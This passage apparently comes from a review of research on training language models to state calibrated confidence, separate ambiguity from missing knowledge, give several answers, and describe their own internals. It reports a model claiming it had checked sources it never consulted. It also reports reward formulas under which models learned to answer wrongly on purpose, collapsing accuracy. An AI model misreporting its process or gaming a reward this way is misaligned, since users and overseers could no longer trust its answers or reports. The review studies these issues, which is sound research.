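| RLVR + answer probability | 63.0 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 53.9 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
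| RLCR | 62.1 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error. Its accuracy was 0.9 points lower than RLVR's, well within the margin of error of about 3 points. On six other sets of questions, RLCR roughly halved the base model's calibration error, while RLVR made calibration worse.

An out-of-domain ECE of 0.21 is still large, and the average combines underconfidence on some datasets with overconfidence on others. On CommonsenseQA, RLCR answered 91.3% of questions correctly but had an ECE of 0.30, so it must have been heavily underconfident. RLVR's ECE there was only 0.09, because the questions were easy enough to justify near-certainty. On SimpleQA, which asks about obscure facts, RLCR was overconfident. It answered 12.1% correctly and had an ECE of 0.34, compared with 0.88 for RLVR.

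A sensible confidence figure can come with a false explanation. For example, one SimpleQA question asks who won the 2018 Jerlov Award, an oceanography prize. Both models named the wrong person, RLVR with 100% confidence and RLCR with 25%. RLCR's figure is far more useful, but the model also wrote in its analysis that reliable sources don't name the winner, although it had not looked anything up.

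For mathematics, the researchers trained the model on 15,000 problems with numerical answers. They also tried a supervised warm-up, in which the model first learned from 500 examples with analyses written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model.

| Trained on mathematics | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC | Out-of-domain accuracy (%) | Out-of-domain ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | 72.9 | 0.26 | 0.47 | 52.5 | 0.49 |
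| RLVR + classifier | 72.9 | 0.10 | 0.78 | 52.5 | 0.27 |
| RLCR | 72.7 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 50.9 | 0.25 |
| Warm-up + RLCR | 72.2 | 0.08 | 0.78 | 43.8 | 0.18 |

RLCR's advantage is smaller here. The classifier was as well calibrated as RLCR on mathematics and much better at separating right answers from wrong ones, though it requires running a second model. The warm-up closed that gap but lowered out-of-domain accuracy by 7 points. The researchers found that the model often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. A one-line instruction not to do so raised accuracy from 43.8% to 49.8%, so most of the loss came from this error rather than from lost knowledge.

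Even without the warm-up, RLCR was 1.6 points below RLVR on out-of-domain accuracy. The conference abstract of *Beyond Binary Rewards* reported "no loss in accuracy". The revised abstract instead says "maintaining strong accuracy", which fits these results better.

Since RLCR changes both the reward and the prompt, the researchers tested each model with and without the written analysis.

| Training | Written analysis | HotpotQA ECE | Out-of-domain ECE | Average length on HotpotQA (tokens) |
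|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | no | 0.37 | 0.46 | 92 |
| RLVR | yes | 0.34 | 0.39 | 224 |
| RLCR | no | 0.09 | 0.26 | 113 |
| RLCR | yes | 0.03 | 0.21 | 249 |

The reward accounts for most of the improvement. Asking an RLVR model to reflect on its uncertainty barely helped on HotpotQA, while the RLCR model kept most of its gain when it skipped the uncertainty analysis. But the RLCR model had written these analyses throughout training, so the test doesn't show how well the reward would work if training had not included them.

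### Do the confidence figures agree with one another?

Damani and colleagues also ran two coherence checks. In the first, they fixed an answer and had the model write several separate analyses of it, each ending in a confidence figure. The figures usually varied little, which is desirable but weak evidence by itself, because a model that always wrote 100% would show no variation. More informatively, confidence varied more when the model also redid its reasoning and could reach different answers.

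The second check tests whether a model's confidence in its different answers to a question adds up to no more than 100%, as it should if only one answer can be right. Model C in the first section broke this rule by giving three capitals 50% each. The researchers sampled several responses per question, averaged the confidence for each distinct answer and added the averages. On HotpotQA, RLCR's totals clustered around 100%. On unfamiliar kinds of question, they often exceeded 100%, though by less than RLVR's, and the RLCR model could still be highly confident in several contradictory answers.

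RLCR has no term that compares rival answers. If each confidence score equaled the true probability of its answer, the totals would obey the rule. But a low ECE doesn't rule out contradictions on a single question, as Model C shows. The next section covers training a model to give several answers at once, which makes the comparison possible within one response.

The model's stated confidence is useful even when imperfect. When the researchers sampled several answers and weighted each one by its stated confidence, the winning answer was right more often than when all answers counted equally.

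### Independent tests of calibration rewards

In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) replicated the main result on a newer model, Qwen3-8B. Compared with RLVR, RLCR reduced ECE from 0.32 to 0.14 on mathematics and from 0.52 to 0.31 on general questions, with slightly higher accuracy on both.

In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) extended the theorem to formulas in which the reward for a correct answer also depends on confidence. Their experiments support RLCR's formula but suggest that other formulas are riskier than Damani and colleagues had found. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with the logarithmic score and with a doubled Brier penalty. In theory, the doubled penalty gives a deliberately wrong answer a higher expected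 reward whenever the chance of being right is below 50%. For the logarithmic score, the threshold is about 65%.

The model's behavior largely matched this prediction. On the hardest questions in a modified HotpotQA, accuracy was 21.0% with a reward for correctness alone and 20.3% with RLCR's reward. It fell to 9.6% with the doubled penalty and 2.0% with the logarithmic score. On one set of mathematics problems, both faulty rewards reduced accuracy to almost zero. Developers therefore can't freely increase the weight on the Brier score to get better calibration.

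A more serious criticism of RLCR is that its confidence figures are too coarse. Wang and colleagues found that before training, three models gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses. Reinforcement learning can only reward figures that the model tries, so it has few chances to reinforce low ones, even when they would score higher. After RLCR, confidence remained concentrated on a few high values. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder mathematics benchmark than on an easier one, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

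*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports an extreme case from its longest run with an RLCR-style reward, on Qwen3-14B. Average confidence stayed between 91% and 93% for 437 training steps, while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. The result shows that calibration isn't automatic, but the researchers had tuned these runs only lightly, so it doesn't show that the method fails on larger models.

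Coarse confidence figures matter most to someone who wants to accept only the safest answers. Suppose a model puts 90% confidence on 1,000 answers and 920 are right. The model is well calibrated, but because all the answers have the same score, no confidence cutoff can select a group of them with an error rate below 5%. Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, measured how many questions a model could answer while keeping errors to 5%. They followed the original training setup on Qwen2.5-7B and found that the model trained with RLCR ranked answers better overall than the one trained with RLVR, but could answer only 0.8% of mathematics questions at that error rate.

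They attribute this to scoring each answer in isolation, which they argue pushes confidence towards 0 or 1. That is true of each training example, but the average over examples favors the true probability. Their experiments are more persuasive than this argument. Adding a reward for using varied confidence levels raised the share of questions from 0.8% to 16.3%. Adding a second reward, for placing right answers above a cutoff computed from many questions and wrong answers below it, raised the share to 42.4%. However, out-of-domain accuracy was 53.6%, compared with 56.6% for RLCR.

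Rodriguez and Rohrbach again found that the original warm-up reduced out-of-domain accuracy, from 56.6% to 50.0%, but Wang and colleagues designed a different one that improved both calibration and accuracy. For each of the model's own responses, it sets a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on the question and 100% if the response is right, or 0% if it is wrong. If the model solves a question 60% of the time, its right answers get a target of 80% and its wrong ones 30%. The model learns confidence from all its responses but learns reasoning only from the correct ones. After this warm-up, RLCR's ECE fell to 0.09 on mathematics and 0.18 on general questions. The loss of accuracy therefore seems to come from the original warm-up's design rather than from supervised preparation in general.

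In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) instead let the user state a required accuracy, t, and the model either answers or abstains. Their basic reward is 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t ÷ (1 − t) for a wrong answer. If t is 90%, a wrong answer earns −9, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the chance of being right exceeds 90%.

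This is closely related to RLCR. If a model answers whenever its confidence exceeds the target t, then multiplying these rewards by 1 − t, averaging them over all targets from 0 to 1 and doubling the result gives exactly RLCR's reward.

An earlier attempt to train a model this way had failed, and He and colleagues traced the failure largely to the training algorithm, which compares several responses to the same question and divides the differences in reward by their spread. If those responses include only right and wrong answers, the division gives a 9-point penalty the same effect as a 1-point penalty. Removing the division, as Damani and colleagues had also done, restored the difference between the penalties.

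With a 4-billion-parameter model, raising the target from 10% to 90% increased abstentions from about 19% to 49% and accuracy on the remaining questions from about 68% to 81%, still below the 90% target. The model's calibration was comparable to RLCR's at this size, and a 30-billion-parameter version was less overconfident than RLCR.

### Overconfidence in leading models

The models in these experiments are small, but overconfidence also affects much stronger ones. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of resolving, and to estimate its chance of resolving each. After they excluded problems that were already solved or badly stated, 87 remained. The model's average estimate was 61.7%, which implies that it would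 resolve about 54. It resolved nine, or 10.3%.

Resolving nine open conjectures is remarkable, but the model's estimates were poor forecasts. Their Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by giving every problem 50%. The estimates did contain some information about relative difficulty, since the model resolved four of the 17 problems to which it gave at least 75%, and five of the other 70. The problems were chosen for their high estimates, which probably exaggerates the overconfidence because it favors problems on which the model overestimated its chances. Predicting success on a research problem is also harder than judging a finished answer.

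*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a test of question answering, avoids these complications. GPT-5.6 Sol had about 98% stated confidence and 82% accuracy. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the standard questions and mildly overconfident when the relevant evidence was buried.

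## Reporting alternative answers, sources of doubt and internal states

A calibrated confidence score shows a user how likely an answer is to be wrong, but not what else the answer might be, why the model is unsure, or what is happening inside the model. In each of four studies, Andreas and his co-authors tried to supply some of this information.

### Ambiguous questions and missing knowledge

A model may be unsure because it lacks knowledge or because the question is unclear. More training won't help it answer "Who is the president of this country?" if nobody has said which country. In *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023) separated these two kinds of doubt by varying the question rather than the model. A model first generates several clarifications, such as "This country refers to the US." They then sample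 answers to each clarified question. If the answers differ from one clarification to the next, the original question was ambiguous. If answers to the same clarified question vary, the model probably lacks the knowledge.

The calculation uses entropy:

entropy of all answers pooled = disagreement between clarifications + average entropy within each clarification

Here are three invented questions, each with two equally likely clarifications. Uncertainty is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

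| Answers under clarification 1 | Answers under clarification 2 | Total | Due to ambiguity | Due to missing knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 100% | B 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| A 50%, B 50% | A 50%, B 50% | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| A 100% | B 50%, C 50% | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

In the first two rows, the pooled answers are half A and half B, so a confidence score of 50% would suit both. But the user should reword the first question and look up the answer to the second.

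Hou and colleagues tested the method with GPT-3.5 Turbo on 200 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset that marks which questions are ambiguous. The ambiguity score separated ambiguous questions from clear ones with an AUROC of 0.72, while other methods, including asking the model directly, scored about 0.55 or less. The AUROC rose to 0.90 when the dataset's own clarifications replaced the generated ones. The method's main weakness is therefore that models often miss ambiguities, which can be subtle in AmbigQA. The method scored 0.81 on a set of instructions with more obvious ambiguities.

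The last column of the table only approximates uncertainty due to missing knowledge. It includes any doubt that the clarifications fail to remove, and Hou and colleagues acknowledged that it departs from the usual definition. A model that confidently gives the same wrong answer under every clarification would score zero on both kinds of doubt.

### Estimating quantities

A single confidence figure is not very useful for an estimate of a quantity, such as an average salary, because the estimate can be wrong by a little or a lot. In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) instead asked models for a probability distribution. The paper appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, and ML Anthology lists the first author of that version as Alana Marzoev.

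The benchmark contains 178 statistics: 43 from job listings on Glassdoor, 61 from PitchBook's data on company finance and 74 from NHANES, a US health survey. Most describe a group defined by up to three randomly chosen conditions, such as the average weight of US adults who have diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. The researchers can calculate the true figure from the dataset, but it is unlikely to appear in a model's training text, so the model has to estimate it from related knowledge. It answers by choosing a type of distribution and its parameters, such as a normal distribution with a mean of 90 kg and a standard deviation of 3 kg.

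One measure of accuracy is the distance between the distribution's mean and the true value. To score the whole distribution, Renda and colleagues used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which extends the Brier score to quantities. For any threshold x, the distribution gives a probability F(x) that the true value is no higher than x. CRPS takes the squared error of that probability and adds it up over all thresholds:

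CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − [1 if x is at or above the true value, otherwise 0])² dx

A low score requires a distribution that is both close to the truth and suitably narrow. To compare statistics with different units, the researchers divided each model's score by the score of an estimate based on five random records from the relevant group. A ratio above 1 in this table means the model did worse than the five-record estimate.

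| Model | Health | Finance | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1.17 | 1.01 | 2.42 |
| o3-mini | 1.35 | 0.99 | 3.17 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.65 | 1.04 | 2.50 |
| GPT-4o | 1.86 | 1.10 | 3.31 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.76 | 1.13 | 4.56 |

A sixth model, Llama 3.1 8B, got the units wrong and did far worse. The abstract describes the models' estimates as about as informative as five samples, which overstates their quality for the job statistics.

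The central estimates of o4-mini were closer to the truth than estimates from five records for 74% of health statistics, 51% of finance statistics and 37% of job statistics. They were closer than estimates from 30 records for 38%, 51% and 9%. The finance figure may not have fallen because a few companies raise enormous sums, so even 30 records give a poor estimate of the average. Updating o4-mini's distribution with five records gave a better estimate than the records alone about 70% of the time in all three domains.

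The models were poorly calibrated. They tended to overestimate, and on finance even the best ones needed three standard deviations either side of the mean to capture 80% of the true values, whereas a calibrated normal distribution captures about 95% within two. Narrower distributions were a good sign of accuracy on health but not reliably on jobs or finance. Changing the prompt, the sampling temperature or the amount of reasoning made little difference. The newest models tested date from April 2025, and there seem to be no published results for later ones, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems.

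### Several answers in one response

Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained a model to give several answers in one response, each with its own confidence. The paper appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning as *Escaping the Mode*. RLVR pushes a model towards the mode, its most likely answer, because each response contains only one answer. When the researchers sampled 30 responses to a medical question from an RLVR model, they got only three different diagnoses. Repeated sampling is also wasteful, because the model writes out much the same reasoning each time.

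In the new method, the model reasons once about the possibilities and then writes exactly K different answers. With confidence scores included, the reward is:

reward = number of correct answers − average Brier score of the K confidences

Suppose a model gives three diagnoses with confidences of 80%, 50% and 30%, and the first two are correct. The average penalty is (0.04 + 0.25 + 0.09) ÷ 3, or about 0.13, so the reward is 2 − 0.13 = 1.87. With K = 1, this method is the same as RLCR, and without the penalty it is a multi-answer version of RLVR.

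If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states that probability honestly, the answer adds this much to the average reward:

p − p(1 − p) ÷ K

This increases with p, so the model does best by listing the K most likely answers and reporting its actual confidence in each. But the penalty for any one answer can't exceed 1 ÷ K, while a correct answer always adds 1. Calibration therefore matters less relative to correctness as the list gets longer.

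A response that repeats an answer gets no reward. On questions with only one right answer, a response also loses its reward for correct formatting if its confidences add up to more than 100%. This rule penalizes the incoherent totals that RLCR often left on unfamiliar questions.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to give three answers on each of three datasets.

- DDXPlus describes patients' symptoms and medical histories. A diagnosis counts as correct if it is on the dataset's list of plausible conditions for that patient.
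- A modified HotpotQA omits one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer each question. Only one answer is correct.
- MBPP contains short programming tasks. Any program that passes the tests is correct.

For comparison, they sampled three separate responses from models trained to give one answer. In the table, coverage measures how many correct answers a set contains. "First answer" is the accuracy of the first answer in a multi-answer response, or of one response from a single-answer model. Token counts are totals for all three answers.

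| Dataset | Training | Coverage | First answer (%) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus | RLVR, single | 0.62 | 50 | 1,191 |
| DDXPlus | RLVR, multi | 0.79 | 42 | 677 |
| DDXPlus | RLCR, single | 0.65 | 55 | 1,378 |
| DDXPlus | RLCR, multi | 0.77 | 43 | 510 |
| HotpotQA | RLVR, single | 0.17 | 19 | 1,466 |
| HotpotQA | RLVR, multi | 0.27 | 19 | 544 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR, single | 0.22 | 17 | 1,782 |
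| HotpotQA | RLCR, multi | 0.27 | 19 | 622 |
| MBPP | RLVR, single | 0.98 | 29 | 512 |
| MBPP | RLVR, multi | 1.35 | 49 | 235 |
| MBPP | RLCR, single | 0.89 | 27 | 518 |
| MBPP | RLCR, multi | 1.38 | 48 | 251 |

Multi-answer training improved coverage on every dataset, but the size of the gains is uncertain because the reported scores don't all fit one definition of coverage. Puri and colleagues describe coverage as the average number of correct answers in a set, but their formula divides by the size of the set. Some MBPP scores exceed 1, so they must be counts. RLVR's 0.17 on HotpotQA can't be a count, because 19% of answers picked at random from the same sets were correct, which means the sets averaged at least 0.19 correct answers each.

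Longer lists also contain a larger share of wrong answers. In a separate test on DDXPlus, where the scores do appear to be the percentage of answers that were correct, the score fell from 78% for sets of two to 62% for sets of five. The average number of correct diagnoses per set still rose, from about 1.6 to 3.1.

Much of the token reduction comes from asking for all the answers at once, which doesn't require new training. When the researchers prompted the single-answer RLVR model for three answers, it used 695 tokens on DDXPlus and 551 on HotpotQA, almost the same as the multi-answer model, but its coverage was lower, at 0.67 and 0.23. The training itself shortened responses substantially only on MBPP.

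The MBPP results look impressive partly because the single-answer models did badly. Even without training, Qwen3-8B got 34% of its first programs right when asked for three, compared with 29% for single-answer RLVR. The test also counts programs as different if their syntax differs at all. In the paper's example of varied output, two of the three programs use the same approach, converting both numbers to text and comparing the lengths.

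The evidence of greater variety is stronger on DDXPlus. Ten three-diagnosis responses contained about eight different diagnoses on average, compared with four in 30 single-answer responses, and more of the different diagnoses were correct. But the accuracy of the first answer fell by 8 to 12 points, which matters to anyone who wants only one diagnosis.

The next table shows calibration error for the first answer and, where the comparison is meaningful, for the whole set. Set ECE compares how often at least one answer in the set is correct with how often the confidences imply one would be.

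| Training | DDXPlus, first | DDXPlus, set | HotpotQA, first | HotpotQA, set | MBPP, first | MBPP, set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR, single | 0.34 | – | 0.48 | – | 0.56 | – |
| RLCR, single | 0.02 | – | 0.13 | – | 0.53 | – |
| RLVR, multi | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| RLCR, multi | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.26 |

The calibration reward worked very well on DDXPlus and helped on MBPP, though the remaining error on MBPP is large. On HotpotQA, multi-answer RLCR was much worse calibrated than single-answer RLCR. The model tended to make its three confidences add up to 100%, which is coherent but implies certainty that one of the three answers is right. The correct answer was among them less than 30% of the time, so calibrated confidences would have added up to less than 30% on average.

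Those lower totals would earn a higher reward, but the model did not learn to produce them. Puri and colleagues attribute this to a strong tendency in the original model that reinforcement learning did not explore enough to overcome. Wang and colleagues found a similar obstacle with single confidence scores.

The same pattern appears in one of the paper's medical examples, where the model assigned 45% to pulmonary embolism, 35% to pneumonia and 20% to tuberculosis. Several diagnoses could be correct at once, so the percentages did not need to add up to 100%. The dataset listed nine plausible conditions for this patient, including pneumonia and tuberculosis but not pulmonary embolism.

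### Descriptions of a model's own internals

RLCR and its multi-answer version check a model's confidence against whether its answers are correct. A model can pass that check by learning which kinds of question it usually gets wrong, without being able to describe how it produced any particular answer. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) instead checked models' descriptions against measurements and experiments on those models.

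They fine-tuned models to answer three kinds of question.

- What does an internal feature represent? A feature is a direction in the model's hidden states that becomes active on certain inputs, such as the names of cities. The researchers inserted the feature into the model's input as if it were a word and trained the model to describe it.
- What would happen if part of a hidden state changed? For example, the researchers processed "Paris is the capital of" but replaced part of the hidden state with the corresponding part from "Rome is the capital of". The model had to predict whether the answer would change, and to what.
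- Did a hint affect the answer? The researchers added a line such as "Hint: The answer is B" to a multiple-choice question. The model had to predict what the answer would be without it.

The researchers could check the last two by making the change and seeing what happened. Feature descriptions are harder to check. In one test, another model compared each description with an existing label. In a second, a model used the description to predict where the feature would be active, and the researchers measured how well the prediction matched the real activity. The labels were often faulty. Of 100 sampled descriptions that scored zero against them, only about 27% were clear errors by the trained model.

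The main question was whether a model has "privileged access" to itself, meaning that it can learn to describe its own internals better than another model can. Models could do this on the two prediction tasks. This table shows the percentage of descriptions that were exactly right.

| Model described | Task | Same model, trained | Other model, trained | Same model, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
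| Qwen3-8B | Changed hidden state | 64.0 | 54.1 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Removed hint | 83.4 | 58.1 | 8.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Changed hidden state | 48.6 | 41.7 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Removed hint | 63.8 | 56.7 | 8.1 |

The other model was Llama-3.1-8B when the target was Qwen3-8B, and vice versa. Each model did best on itself, so the advantage isn't simply that one of them is better at the task. The low scores without training suggest that asking an ordinary model why it gave an answer is a poor way to find out.

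It is less clear that the trained models read their own hidden states. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B without showing it the replacement hidden state, its score fell only from 64.0% to 59.9%, still higher than the 54.1% that Llama scored with that information. Most of Qwen3-8B's success must therefore have come from the text of the question and what it had learned about Qwen's usual behavior.

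When models described the features of Llama-3.1-8B, being similar to it mattered more than being the same model. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76 out of 100 on its own features and its close relative Llama-3-8B scored 77, compared with 74 for the much larger Llama-3.1-70B and 70 for Qwen3-8B. On complete hidden states, which the models had not seen in training, the two small Llamas again scored almost the same (50 and 49), far ahead of the larger Llama (34) and Qwen (21). Apparently, a model with similar hidden states can use them directly, while a less similar model first has to learn to translate them.

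Researchers still dispute whether such descriptions reveal anything that an outside observer couldn't infer. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), Millicent Li and colleagues examined methods that turn hidden states into text and concluded that the field needs purpose-built benchmarks and better experimental controls to answer this question.

These experiments also differ from self-explanation in the ordinary sense, because the descriptions concern the original model, while the model that writes them has changed through fine-tuning. In *Introspective Coupling*, a follow-up that Andreas also co-authored, Guo, Ruis and colleagues found that models trained to explain the predictions of a similar model often gave explanations that matched their own current behavior better than the other model's. This happened only when the explanations used for training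 stayed close enough to the trained model's behavior as it changed.

*Introspective Interpretability*, a post on the website of Andreas's lab at MIT CSAIL, proposes a stricter test. If developers train a medical model to be less influenced by users' suggestions, its explanations should change to reflect that. And if they train it only to say that it ignores such suggestions, it should start ignoring them.
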